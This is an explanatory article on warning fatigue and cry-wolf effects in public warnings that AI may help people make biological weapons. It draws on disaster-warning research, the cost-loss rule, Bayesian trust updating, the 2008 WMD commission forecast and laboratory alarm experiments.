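# Warning Fatigue and Cry-Wolf Effects in Warnings about AI and Biological Weapons

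## What the cry-wolf question is and why it arises for AI and biological weapons

Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and government officials have repeatedly warned that AI could help people make biological weapons. Often they have not published the evidence, because the details might be dangerous. Suppose a company attaches such a warning to each new model for several years. No attack follows, and nobody outside the company can check its tests. Then new tests reveal a much more serious risk, and the company warns again in much the same words, still without showing its evidence. By then, officials, journalists and the public may have stopped listening, and they would respond no more to this warning than to the earlier ones, even though this one has strong evidence behind it.

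People who work on disaster warnings call this problem the *cry-wolf effect*. It is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings from the same source proved false, or because the audience believes they did. The boy lies in the familiar version of the fable, but the wolf is real in an older version, which Mackie (2011) takes to be the original in *Crying Wolf*, a review of research on disaster warnings. The boy sees the wolf each time, but the villagers make so much noise running out that they scare it off before they see it. They decide there never was a wolf and stay home when it comes back. A warning about AI can seem false in the same way. If a developer blocks dangerous requests because of its own test results and no attack follows, an onlooker sees the same outcome as if the danger had been imaginary.

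### What the warnings claim

An *AI-bio warning* is a public claim that AI does, or soon will, make biological weapons easier to obtain or more harmful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, includes both kinds of claim. Several of the experts held that general-purpose language models lower the barriers for people with little training. Others were more concerned about specialised biological design software, which may expand what skilled people can attempt. Some also cautioned that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through hands-on practice, so nobody can say with confidence how much an AI system's answers help in the laboratory.

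The warnings come often and are usually worded cautiously. Euronews reported one in June in *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). In July the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cautioned in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI agents with biological software "may create capabilities" that testers would miss if they examined either alone. In September the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported biological weapons work (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026).

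Most of these claims depend on *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task that comes from using an AI system, compared with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Researchers therefore measure uplift by giving two groups of people the same tasks and letting only one group use AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that made the same comparison in a working laboratory, where novices attempted five practical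 tasks over eight weeks. A person can score well on written problems and still fail in the laboratory, so a listener who hears only that AI "gives uplift" cannot tell which kind of performance the speaker means.

### Why the evidence stays hidden

The reason authors give most often is the *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several forms. Specific data can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without any data. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points to a promising route to harm among facts that are already public. A person who wants to do damage has a great many options to search through, and an expert who names the best ones shortens the search. By this reasoning, a developer that reports exactly where its model helped also shortens an attacker's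 search, even if every fact in the report is already public. The warning itself carries some of the same hazard. Conspicuous silence does too, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable.

AI developers have turned this reasoning into working rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts test evidence by how widely developers should share it. Under its tiers, developers should generally publish the research question, the broad method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They should share full threat models and detailed analysis only with trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. They should keep a model's specific weaknesses and training data private. The detailed methods of uplift studies also fall outside the public tier.

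Under one provision, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk if results indicate that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Some experts whom the Forum consulted wanted more openness than usual when results indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If both positions were followed, the public would see more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Outsiders might then be unable to tell a warning based on a strong finding from one based on a weak finding.

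Researchers sometimes publish despite the hazard. In the laboratory trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication after weighing the risks.

Security classification is a separate reason for withholding evidence, and it restricts officials more than companies. An official who has read classified test results or intelligence may be allowed to express concern but not to explain it. Governments classify material partly to protect the people and methods that supplied it, so even evidence that would not help a weapon-maker can be classified.

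Companies may also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the safety documentation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with new models in spring 2025. None of the three gave full details of how testers had got the best performance out of the model. Reed and colleagues suggest that such details might help attackers or be worth money to competitors. Readers cannot tell which reason applied, or whether the companies left the details out because the evidence was weak.

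*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, offers a partial solution. A developer would give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in its own report. The public still could not check the evidence, but an organization with no product to sell would have checked it.

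### False, unresolved and unverifiable warnings

Critics of AI-bio warnings sometimes conflate the complaint that those giving the warning showed no proof at the time with the complaint that the harm they warned of never happened.

A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that then does not happen in the stated time and place. The clearest cases come from tornado forecasting, because each US National Weather Service warning names an area and a period. Forecasters can therefore sort every case as a hit (they warned and a tornado came), a false alarm (they warned and none came), a *missed event* (harm came without a warning) or an all-clear (there was neither warning nor tornado). The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were false alarms, or false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms). *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts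 the ratio at 74% for US tornado warnings over the preceding five years. The ratio does not include missed events, so forecasters can lower it by warning only in the surest cases, but they will then miss more tornadoes.

Nobody can work out such a ratio for a claim that AI "could soon" help a novice build a weapon. The claim gives no place or deadline, and it concerns what people would be able to do, which may be true for years before anyone tries. It is an *unresolved alarm*, a warning that no observed outcome has shown to be right or wrong, often because it gave no date, probability or test. Technical documents have a similar gap. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they examined specified what results would have overturned its conclusions about chemical and biological capabilities. The sample is small, but they had picked the reports from among the most detailed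 then available.

An unresolved alarm does not become a false alarm just because no attack has happened. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note for people who issue warnings, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which was not a mistake merely because the house did not burn down. The comparison is fair but limited, because an insurer can point to fire statistics for a whole city, while someone who issues a one-off warning with no stated probability has no comparable evidence. A warning that no outcome could count against cannot be supported by any outcome either, so the person who issues it builds no track record.

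An *unverifiable warning* is one whose evidence the audience cannot inspect, whether or not the warning is true. In January 2018, people across Hawaii received an emergency alert of an incoming missile, which they had no means of checking and which turned out to be false. In early 2022, US officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, kept most of their sources secret, and were right. Many warnings about AI and biological weapons are unverifiable and have not yet been proved right or wrong, so listeners have little to go on except their opinion of the speaker.

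### Tiredness, disbelief and doubt

Researchers do not use consistent terms for the effects of repeated warnings. Major and Atwood (2013), in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*, note that writers often use the two terms in that title interchangeably. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, found that disaster research does not distinguish the cry-wolf effect from warning fatigue. The thesis does not distinguish them sharply either, since its questionnaire treats false alarms as one component of warning fatigue, alongside trust, over-warning, scepticism and helplessness.

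Distinguishing warning fatigue from the cry-wolf effect is useful for AI-bio warnings because the two have different causes and remedies. *Warning fatigue* is a weaker response caused by the number or length of warnings, even if the audience still believes the source. A legislator's assistant who believes nine reports on AI and biology but leaves the tenth unread has warning fatigue. Fewer and shorter reports would help. The cry-wolf effect occurs only when the audience believes the source has been wrong before, and the source can counter it only with a better record or a convincing explanation of past errors.

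When nobody can check a warning, people may doubt it even if it is the first its source has issued. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), reprinted by Portside, the public health writer Katelyn Jetelina asks whether warnings that AI could threaten humanity are accurate, a ploy to raise a company's value before it sells shares, or a distraction from other complaints about the industry, and answers "I don't know". Jetelina does not accuse anyone of an earlier false alarm. The doubt arises because a company with an interest in seeming powerful is describing the power of its own product. Evidence or a trusted outside checker might remove that doubt, but issuing fewer warnings would not.

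If a survey finds that concern about AI and biological weapons has fallen, the cause could be any of these reactions, or a sensible judgement that the risk is lower than people had thought.

### The causal chain

The claim that repeated warnings weaken later ones is really a chain of five claims, each of which can fail separately.

1. **A source issues a warning.** Researchers need a record of who spoke, when, to whom, what exactly they claimed, whether they gave a date or probability, and what evidence they showed. To study fatigue they also need the number and length of warnings from every source. Mackie's thesis suggests that media talk about bushfires over the winter may have tired residents before the official warnings began.

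2. **The audience observes an outcome, or observes none.** This takes two measurements: what happened, and what people think happened. They can differ even for tornadoes, since, as Trainor and colleagues point out, no mechanism exists to tell the public that a particular warning was a false alarm.

3. **The audience judges the source.** The quantity to measure is *credibility*, meaning how likely an audience thinks it is that a source is both competent and honest. Surveys should ask about competence and honesty separately. Someone who thinks a laboratory misread its tests may forgive it sooner than someone who thinks it invented a danger to impress investors.

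4. **Trust or attention changes.** A single poll cannot show a change. Researchers have to question the same people before and after, and compare them with similar people who did not meet the earlier warnings, because trust in companies and governments also moves for unrelated reasons. Attention needs its own measure, such as whether people open a report and how long they spend on it.

5. **The response to the next warning changes.** The best measure is what people do: take shelter, run the story, hold the hearing, pay for the safeguard. What they say they would do is weaker evidence.

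Researchers who find that false alarms predict how people respond to warnings cannot safely assume that people's beliefs about false alarms explain the link. In the tornado study by Trainor and colleagues, a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but it did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were. Something other than that belief apparently linked false alarms to behaviour, contrary to what the cry-wolf fable would suggest.

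Mackie's thesis distinguishes rapid-onset disasters, which arrive soon after the warning and roughly where forecasters said, from disasters with a long lead time, which authorities warn about for months or years without knowing when, where or how badly they will strike. The studies that found little warning fatigue were about rapid-onset disasters. Warnings about AI and biological weapons are about the second kind, so those findings may not apply to them.

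### The public, journalists and officials

Most research on false alarms concerns households deciding whether to protect themselves. A family under a tornado warning can shelter in a basement and knows within the hour whether the tornado came. Members of the public who hear a warning about AI and biological weapons can do little except pay attention, worry or support a policy. Their response is harder to observe, and ignoring the warning has no consequences for them that day.

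Journalists both receive warnings and pass them on to the public. They decide whether a warning is news and how much doubt to include in the story. A reporter may fully believe a company and still not cover its fifth similar announcement because it is no longer new. The public then hears fewer warnings, and a researcher who surveyed only the public could mistake the effect of reduced coverage for a loss of trust.

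Officials differ from both because some of them can see the evidence. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, government agencies may receive detailed analysis that the public never will, so a security agency may be able to check a warning that a newspaper reader cannot. Officials also answer for missed events, which gives them a reason to keep listening to a source that has been wrong. But legislators and ministers who don't receive the analysis may know no more than the public, and they decide on laws and budgets.

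## How much a reasonable listener should lower their trust after a false or unresolved alarm

A legislator who pays less attention to the tenth warning than to the first may be making a mistake, or may have learned something about the people issuing the warnings. Telling which requires a standard for how far trust should fall. Under the standard that probability theory provides, a single false alarm about a rare disaster usually justifies only a small loss of trust. Whether people actually respond this way is an empirical question.

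### When a warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters judge the value of a warning with the *cost-loss rule*. Protection costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and a disaster that strikes unprotected people causes a loss of L. If the probability of the disaster is p, the average loss without protection is pL, so protection is the better choice whenever p is greater than C/L. If protection prevents only part of the damage, L is the part it prevents.

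*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to the fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he shouted only when the chance was just over 10%, about 90% of his warnings would be false alarms, but the villagers would still do better by running out every time. The villagers in the story stop responding when about two warnings in three have been false.

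The rule allows even more false alarms when the possible loss is very large. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, a 2% chance of that loss is more than enough to justify it. Suppose that a source warns only when it puts the chance of an event at 2%, and that it is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. On average, an event will follow only one in 50 of its warnings. If the warnings are independent, there is about a 50% chance that no event will follow any of 34 consecutive warnings, and a 36% chance that none will follow any of 50. An audience that counted only hits and false alarms would conclude that this source was useless.

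In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a machine-learning volcano forecast on old seismic records to estimate the losses it would have prevented. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecast would have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, because closing a few trails is cheap. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophic loss of $20 million. An average missed eruption then costs $4 million, as much as eight false alarms. But the Ontake result is based on a single eruption, and the savings depend on hikers still obeying alerts after dozens of false ones. Ardid and colleagues support more precautionary thresholds only if authorities can keep the public's trust.

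Under this rule, listeners who agree on the probability can still reach different decisions. C is small for an AI developer that adds a filter to its chatbot and large for a legislature that bans a line of research, so the same 2% probability might justify the filter but not the ban. Someone who announces "this is dangerous" without giving a probability has in effect chosen one value of C/L for everybody. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend that forecasters state probabilities and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs.

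They also worked out what a source should do if listeners punish false alarms anyway. Their simplest version assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common, and that the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the source starts to warn. The source then does best to warn only once the probability reaches about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the plain cost-loss rule but makes sense if the public is intolerant of false alarms.

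Raising the threshold for warning helps much less when an event is rare and the source seldom has a high-confidence forecast. In Roulston and Smith's calculations for rare events and listeners intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold cut average costs by less than 5%. A source that waits for near-certainty about a rare event will hardly ever warn. Warnings about biological weapons seem to fit this case better than storm warnings do.

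### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells the fable with a boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist. The next day he gives the same warning, only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. The essay's moral is that a long run of false alarms is normal before a catastrophe and is only weak evidence that the catastrophe will not happen.

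If the boy is right that there is a 5% chance of a wolf each time he warns, the probability of two days without a wolf is about 90%, so the villagers had learned almost nothing about him when they stopped coming. The probability of an unbroken run of warnings without a wolf would fall below 5% only at the 59th warning.

But a bad forecaster can use the same arithmetic to defend himself. A boy who says 5% when the true chance is one in a thousand will also see no wolf on the first two days, and most likely none in the first 59, so he can give the same defence for years. In the parable, the wolf comes on the third day. That is strong evidence for the boy, because a wolf was fifty times as likely to come that day if the chance was 5% as it was if the chance was one in a thousand. Villagers who have heard only the first two warnings don't have that evidence, so they can't tell whether the boy's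 5% is accurate or far too high.

Calibration is also a low standard. If wolves come to a village on one day in twenty, a boy who shouts "5%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his warnings are useless because they never give anyone a reason to treat one day differently from another. A reader who commented on the essay distinguished between a boy who says every day that a wolf might come that evening and one who raises the alarm whenever he thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a wolf is already in the village. The reader could see why villagers would start to ignore the second boy, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms.

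The essay's examples show that whether a warning is judged false depends heavily on what counts as an event. It lists H1N1 influenza among the outbreaks that "didn't become global pandemics", but the World Health Organization declared H1N1 a pandemic in June 2009. The disease was milder than many people had feared, and the correct warning is now remembered as false.

Listeners also have a practical reason to be less forgiving than the parable recommends. In *Cry-wolf syndrome in recommendation*, Li, Li and Liang modelled a manufacturer that hires a forecaster to advise it on how much capacity to build, and that follows the advice less after earlier advice turned out badly. If the forecaster's skill is fixed, this reaction only hurts the manufacturer, but if the forecaster can invest in accuracy, the threat of losing influence can push it to do so. The threat works only when the manufacturer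 eventually finds out whether the advice was good.

### A forecast with a date: the 2008 commission

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up under the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made an unusually testable prediction. Its report, *World at Risk*, said it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, publicly agreed.

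The forecast had a deadline and something close to a probability, which most AI-bio warnings lack. It is still hard to score, for three reasons.

The commissioners predicted an attack "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", so if no attack came, they could credit the response. Their later assessments make that defence difficult for the early part of the period. In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009), the commission wrote that the US government had taken some of the necessary actions but was not keeping pace with the threat. In January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) gave the government's ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack an F, which meant no attention or action. But these assessments covered only the United States and the first fourteen months of a five-year forecast. The 2010 report card also allowed for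 luck, since terrorist groups might become less hostile or an attack might fail in execution.

The second is the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction". Congress asked the commission to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the commissioners chose to write only about biological and nuclear ones. A terrorist attack with chlorine gas would therefore count under the mandate but perhaps not under the report.

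The third is scale, since the forecast did not specify how many people an attack had to harm. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast depended on a government estimate, and that the attack in that estimate could be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. If the forecast did depend on that estimate, agreement from McConnell, the head of US intelligence, was also weaker support than it seemed, because he may have been endorsing the government's own figure.

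Few readers would have pictured an attack consisting of a single letter. The headlines that the commission collected on its website included CNN's "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says" and one from The Hill that called the attack "major", and both left out the condition attached to the forecast.

By the end of 2013, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon. In April of that year, a man in Mississippi had posted letters containing ricin, a poison from castor beans, to President Obama and two others, but nobody died. The forecast was a false alarm if read as the headlines encouraged, though the ricin letters might make it true on the loosest reading. Other predictions in the usual lists of failures also depend on how they are read. The magazine Reason, drawing on a collection by the political scientist John Mueller, lists assaults that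 never came, including a chemical or biological attack that Bill Clinton had considered 100% certain in a period beginning in 2000. But anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001.

### What one non-event should do to trust

Suppose that a listener takes the ordinary reading and scores the 2008 forecast as a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives the size of the correction. The listener starts with odds between two views, for example that the forecaster is right about the risk or that a sceptic is. They then multiply those odds by how probable the outcome was on one view compared with the other:

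new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome if the sceptic is right ÷ probability of the outcome if the forecaster is right)

If we treat "more likely than not" as 50% and assume the sceptic put the chance of an attack at 2%, the probability of no attack was 50% on the commission's view and 98% on the sceptic's. The absence of an attack therefore shifts the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of about 2 (0.98 ÷ 0.50 = 1.96). A listener who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the sceptic by about 2 to 1. One who had favoured the commission by 4 to 1 should still favour it by about 2 to 1.

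If the forecaster says 5% and the sceptic 0.5%, they disagree by a factor of ten, but both expect nothing to happen, so a non-event is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view. The sceptic gave it a probability of 0.995 and the forecaster 0.95, a ratio of about 1.05. It would take about 15 non-events in a row to produce the same 2 to 1 shift. If each forecast covers five years, as the commission's did, that is about 75 years.

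| Forecaster's probability | Sceptic's probability | Shift towards the sceptic if nothing happens | Shift towards the forecaster if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 50% | 2% | 1.96 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.05 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Vague wording such as "more likely than not" protects forecasters from losing trust when they are wrong, because it covers both 51% and 90%. A failed forecast of 90% should reduce a listener's trust in the forecaster, measured in odds, by a factor about five times as large as a failed forecast of 50% would.

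An escape clause also reduces the loss of trust. A listener might think there was a one in four chance that governments acted decisively enough to cut the risk to the sceptic's 2%. If the commission was right, the probability of no attack would then be 62% (three quarters of 50% plus one quarter of 98%), and the shift towards the sceptic would fall from a factor of 1.96 to about 1.6.

Lower trust need not change what the listener does. Someone who gives equal weight to a 50% and a 2% chance of an attack should estimate the chance at 26%. After one non-event, the estimate falls to 18% if the same two views apply to the next five years. That listener should still take any precaution with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) below 0.18. For someone undecided between 5% and 0.5%, the estimate falls only from 2.75% to 2.70%, so a person who stops listening after one such false alarm has overreacted.

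A reasonable listener's trust should fall much faster when bold forecasts fail repeatedly. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, a critique from the month the commission reported, traces the earlier predictions of one commissioner, Graham Allison. In 1995 Allison saw "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade, unless governments took determined action. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America more likely than not within ten years, and two years later he repeated the judgement without shortening the period. If the 1995 statement meant 50%, its failure and that of the commission's forecast together shift the odds by a factor of nearly 4 towards a sceptic who gave each a 2% chance. The 2004 prediction adds little evidence, because its ten years include all five of the commission's.

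The Cato critique also objects that the commission never explained how it arrived at its probability. A year later the commissioners listed four grounds: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organization to use them, and the technology was spreading. These are reasons to think the risk was real and growing, but none of them shows why the probability should be 50% rather than 5%.

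A listener should check how a list of failed warnings was compiled. *Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012) collects alarming statements going back to 1974, when the physicist Theodore Taylor warned that in ten or fifteen years it would be too late to stop the making of crude atomic bombs. The collection shows that experts have often been too confident, but it can't be used to calculate a false alarm ratio because it isn't a representative sample of all expert predictions, including the correct ones and those that weren't alarming.

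### What an unresolved alarm can reveal

Under Bayes' rule, a listener should change the odds that a source is accurate only after an outcome that is more or less probable if the source is accurate than if it isn't. After an unresolved alarm, the listener sees the same thing whether the warning was sound or baseless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same.

Years without an attack are very weak evidence against a warning. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5% if the warning is false and 1% if it is true. Each year without an attack then lowers the odds that the warning is true by about 0.5%, so halving those odds would take nearly 140 years.

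However, listeners also observe a source's decision to issue an alarm, and some sources may be more likely than others to issue one. The National Interest's *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* quotes Michael Sheehan, a former counterterrorism official in New York City, on the incentive to exaggerate: "It's always safer to predict the worst". Sheehan explained that people rarely hold the exaggerators to account if nothing happens. A listener who accepts this will expect self-interested sources to raise the alarm more often than honest ones, and can learn something about a source from how often it does so.

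In a hypothetical example, a listener gives odds of 4 to 1 that a source is honest rather than self-interested. An honest source would issue an alarm in 30% of periods, when its evidence warrants one, while a self-interested source would issue one in 90% of periods regardless of the evidence. Each alarm is therefore a third as likely to come from an honest source, so the odds fall to 4 to 3 after the first alarm and 4 to 9 after the second. After two periods with alarms, the probability that the source is honest has dropped from 80% to 31%, even though no one has observed an outcome.

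In this example, silence restores trust quickly. The honest source stays quiet in 70% of periods and the self-interested one in 10%, so one quiet period multiplies the odds of honesty by seven, from 4:9 back to about 3:1. A developer that sometimes reports "we tested this model and found no added danger" gives listeners a reason to believe it when it reports the opposite. This supports the experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum who wanted more openness about reassuring results.

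The result depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for AI.

Repeated alarms count as separate evidence only if each period is a fresh test. Storms come and go, but once an AI model can give dangerous help, its successors probably can too, and an honest developer will keep saying so. Suppose an honest source that has issued one alarm has a 95% chance of issuing another. The second alarm then counts very slightly in favour of honesty, and the odds stay close to 4 to 3. A listener who treats ten warnings about ten successive models as ten separate signs of bad faith is counting the same fact repeatedly.

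The listener also has to know the two rates. Nobody has measured how often an honest AI company would warn about biological weapons, because that depends on how dangerous the models are, which is in dispute. If the danger is high, an honest company will issue alarms in 90% of periods as well, so the alarms don't help the listener judge a company's motives. A listener who starts out assuming the risk is low will take each alarm as evidence of dishonesty, while one who assumes it is high will not. The same warnings can therefore make the two listeners disagree more, even though both reason correctly from their starting assumptions.

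The direction of the self-interest matters just as much. Some critics think AI companies gain from sounding powerful, but a company might equally fear that a warning will bring regulation or delay a product, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. If a self-interested company of this second kind would issue an alarm in only 10% of periods, each alarm triples the odds that the source is honest, and two alarms raise them from 4:1 to 36:1. A listener has to decide which pressure is stronger for a given source before drawing conclusions about its motive.

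Listeners also need to notice when a company isn't raising alarms. If newspapers report alarms but ignore reassuring results, readers will hear only alarms from both honest and self-interested companies, and the two will look alike.

The example has only two types of source, but real sources have mixed motives. A company can want attention and also be right. If a listener does conclude that a source would have issued its alarm whatever the evidence, they should return to the estimate of the danger they would have held without the alarm, and go no lower, because an untrustworthy warning is not evidence of safety.

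### Two models of warning and trust

In the examples so far, the source does not respond to the listener. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) analyses a game in which each side anticipates the other. An authority has a detector that reads "threat" or "no threat" and is right with a known probability. The authority decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee, who hears the order but cannot see the reading, then decides whether to leave. Both sides lose something if the evacuee leaves when there is no threat and much more if the evacuee stays when there is one, but they may weigh these losses differently.

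The evacuee follows a version of the cost-loss rule and leaves if the probability of a threat, given the order, exceeds the cost of leaving divided by the harm that leaving would prevent. A conflict arises when the detector is fairly good but not good enough and the evacuee finds leaving more costly, relative to the harm, than the authority does. The authority then wants people to leave even on a "no threat" reading, because the detector might be wrong. The evacuee wants to leave only on a "threat" reading, but can't tell which reading prompted the order. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the authority always orders an evacuation on a "threat" reading and sometimes on a "no threat" reading. The evacuee knows this and obeys only some of the time.

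Rigos and colleagues call this the cry-wolf effect, although their game has only one round and doesn't require an earlier false alarm. All the players are rational. The evacuee discounts the order because they know the authority's incentives but can't see its evidence. People who hear an unverifiable warning about AI are in the same position.

Rigos and colleagues' preferred remedy is a better detector. Once a "no threat" reading is reliable enough, the authority has no reason to order an evacuation after one, so the evacuee can trust every order. But the evacuee must know that the detector has improved. For an AI company, this would mean showing outsiders how accurate its tests are, even if it keeps the results secret. Making orders more expensive to issue also restores belief, because the authority will then give fewer of them on weak evidence, but the expense is a waste. In the model,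 it also helps to announce evacuation drills in advance, so that people do not come to associate a real order with an exercise.

The evacuation game has no history, so it cannot show how trust declines over time. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated this with a river that floods in some years and forecasters who issue a warning when the probability of a flood passes a set threshold. How well the community prepares depends equally on its memory of past floods, which fades by 2.8% in each year without damage, and its trust in the warnings. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood, and stays the same when there is neither warning nor flood.

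In one run of the model, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 depleted the community's trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it still did more damage than in a version of the model where preparedness depended on memory alone. In further runs, forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, even when protection cost nothing, because each false alarm reduced the response to later floods.

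Trust mattered most in communities with high flood defences. Floods there are rare, so memories of them fade and forecasters have few chances to regain trust by being right. Attacks with biological weapons are rarer than floods, so a source that warns of them may go decades without such a chance.

Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their account of trust. Their model also differs from Bayes' rule in an important way, since a false alarm lowers trust by 0.1 whether the forecasters thought a flood was almost certain or barely likely enough to warn about. The simulated community therefore makes the same mistake as the villagers in the parable, and the model shows what the consequences would be if people made it. The model does not cover unresolved alarms, because every simulated year ends with or without a flood and everyone can see which.

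## What laboratory experiments on false alarms found

Sawada and colleagues had to assume how much trust a community loses after a false alarm. Psychologists and economists have measured this loss in experiments, usually by giving people a warning, letting them decide how to respond and then showing them what happened. Most of these experiments found a cry-wolf effect, but its size varied widely and was largest when people could not check the alarms themselves.

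### Cancelled shocks

Much of this research goes back to *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He threatened participants with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. According to the science magazine Nautilus, each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. Participants in most later studies had less to fear, since they could lose only points or a few dollars.

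*False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), guidance for people who issue warnings, advises that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Mackie cautions that people respond differently to repeated false alarms. LeClerc's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites a 2001 study that also linked tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognise their cause. Forecasters who cancel a hurricane warning can explain that the storm turned out to sea, and people who hear no explanation may conclude that the forecaster is unreliable. People who warn about AI and biological weapons can seldom give such an explanation, because there is no moment at which anyone can announce that the danger has passed.

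### Alarms that people could not check

Researchers who study control rooms and cockpits describe an alarm system by its *validity*, the share of its alarms that are real. Validity is 1 minus the false alarm ratio, so when validity is 0.25, three in four alarms are false. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews earlier work on validity and reports four new experiments with 256 participants in total.

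Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real, which is called *probability matching*. Only about 10% answered every alarm when 75% were real or none when 25% were real. Matching leads to more mistakes than either of those strategies. If three alarms in four are real, someone who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers three in four at random is right only 62.5% of the time.

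In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. They had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back, and they earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. Alarm validity ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across students but stayed the same for each student, and all of them saw the system's exact record before the main trials.

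By the second block of 100 trials, students answered about 16% of alarms when the validity was 0.1 and nearly all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Validity accounted for 54% of the variation between participants. At low validity, the averages looked like probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a validity of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all. A survey that reported only the average response to warnings about AI and biological weapons could hide a similar split.

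In every group, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. Manzey and colleagues changed its validity, the share of its alarms that were correct, only by changing how common faults were, from about 5% of containers to about 82%. Students therefore obeyed the detector when faults were common and ignored it when they were rare. People who warn of events as rare as biological attacks face this problem even with good tests.

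Ignoring the alarms was often sensible in this experiment. The scoring penalised a missed fault and a false alarm equally, so a student whose alarms were usually false scored best by ignoring them all. Under the cost-loss rule, ignoring them would be a serious mistake if missing an event did far more harm than taking a precaution.

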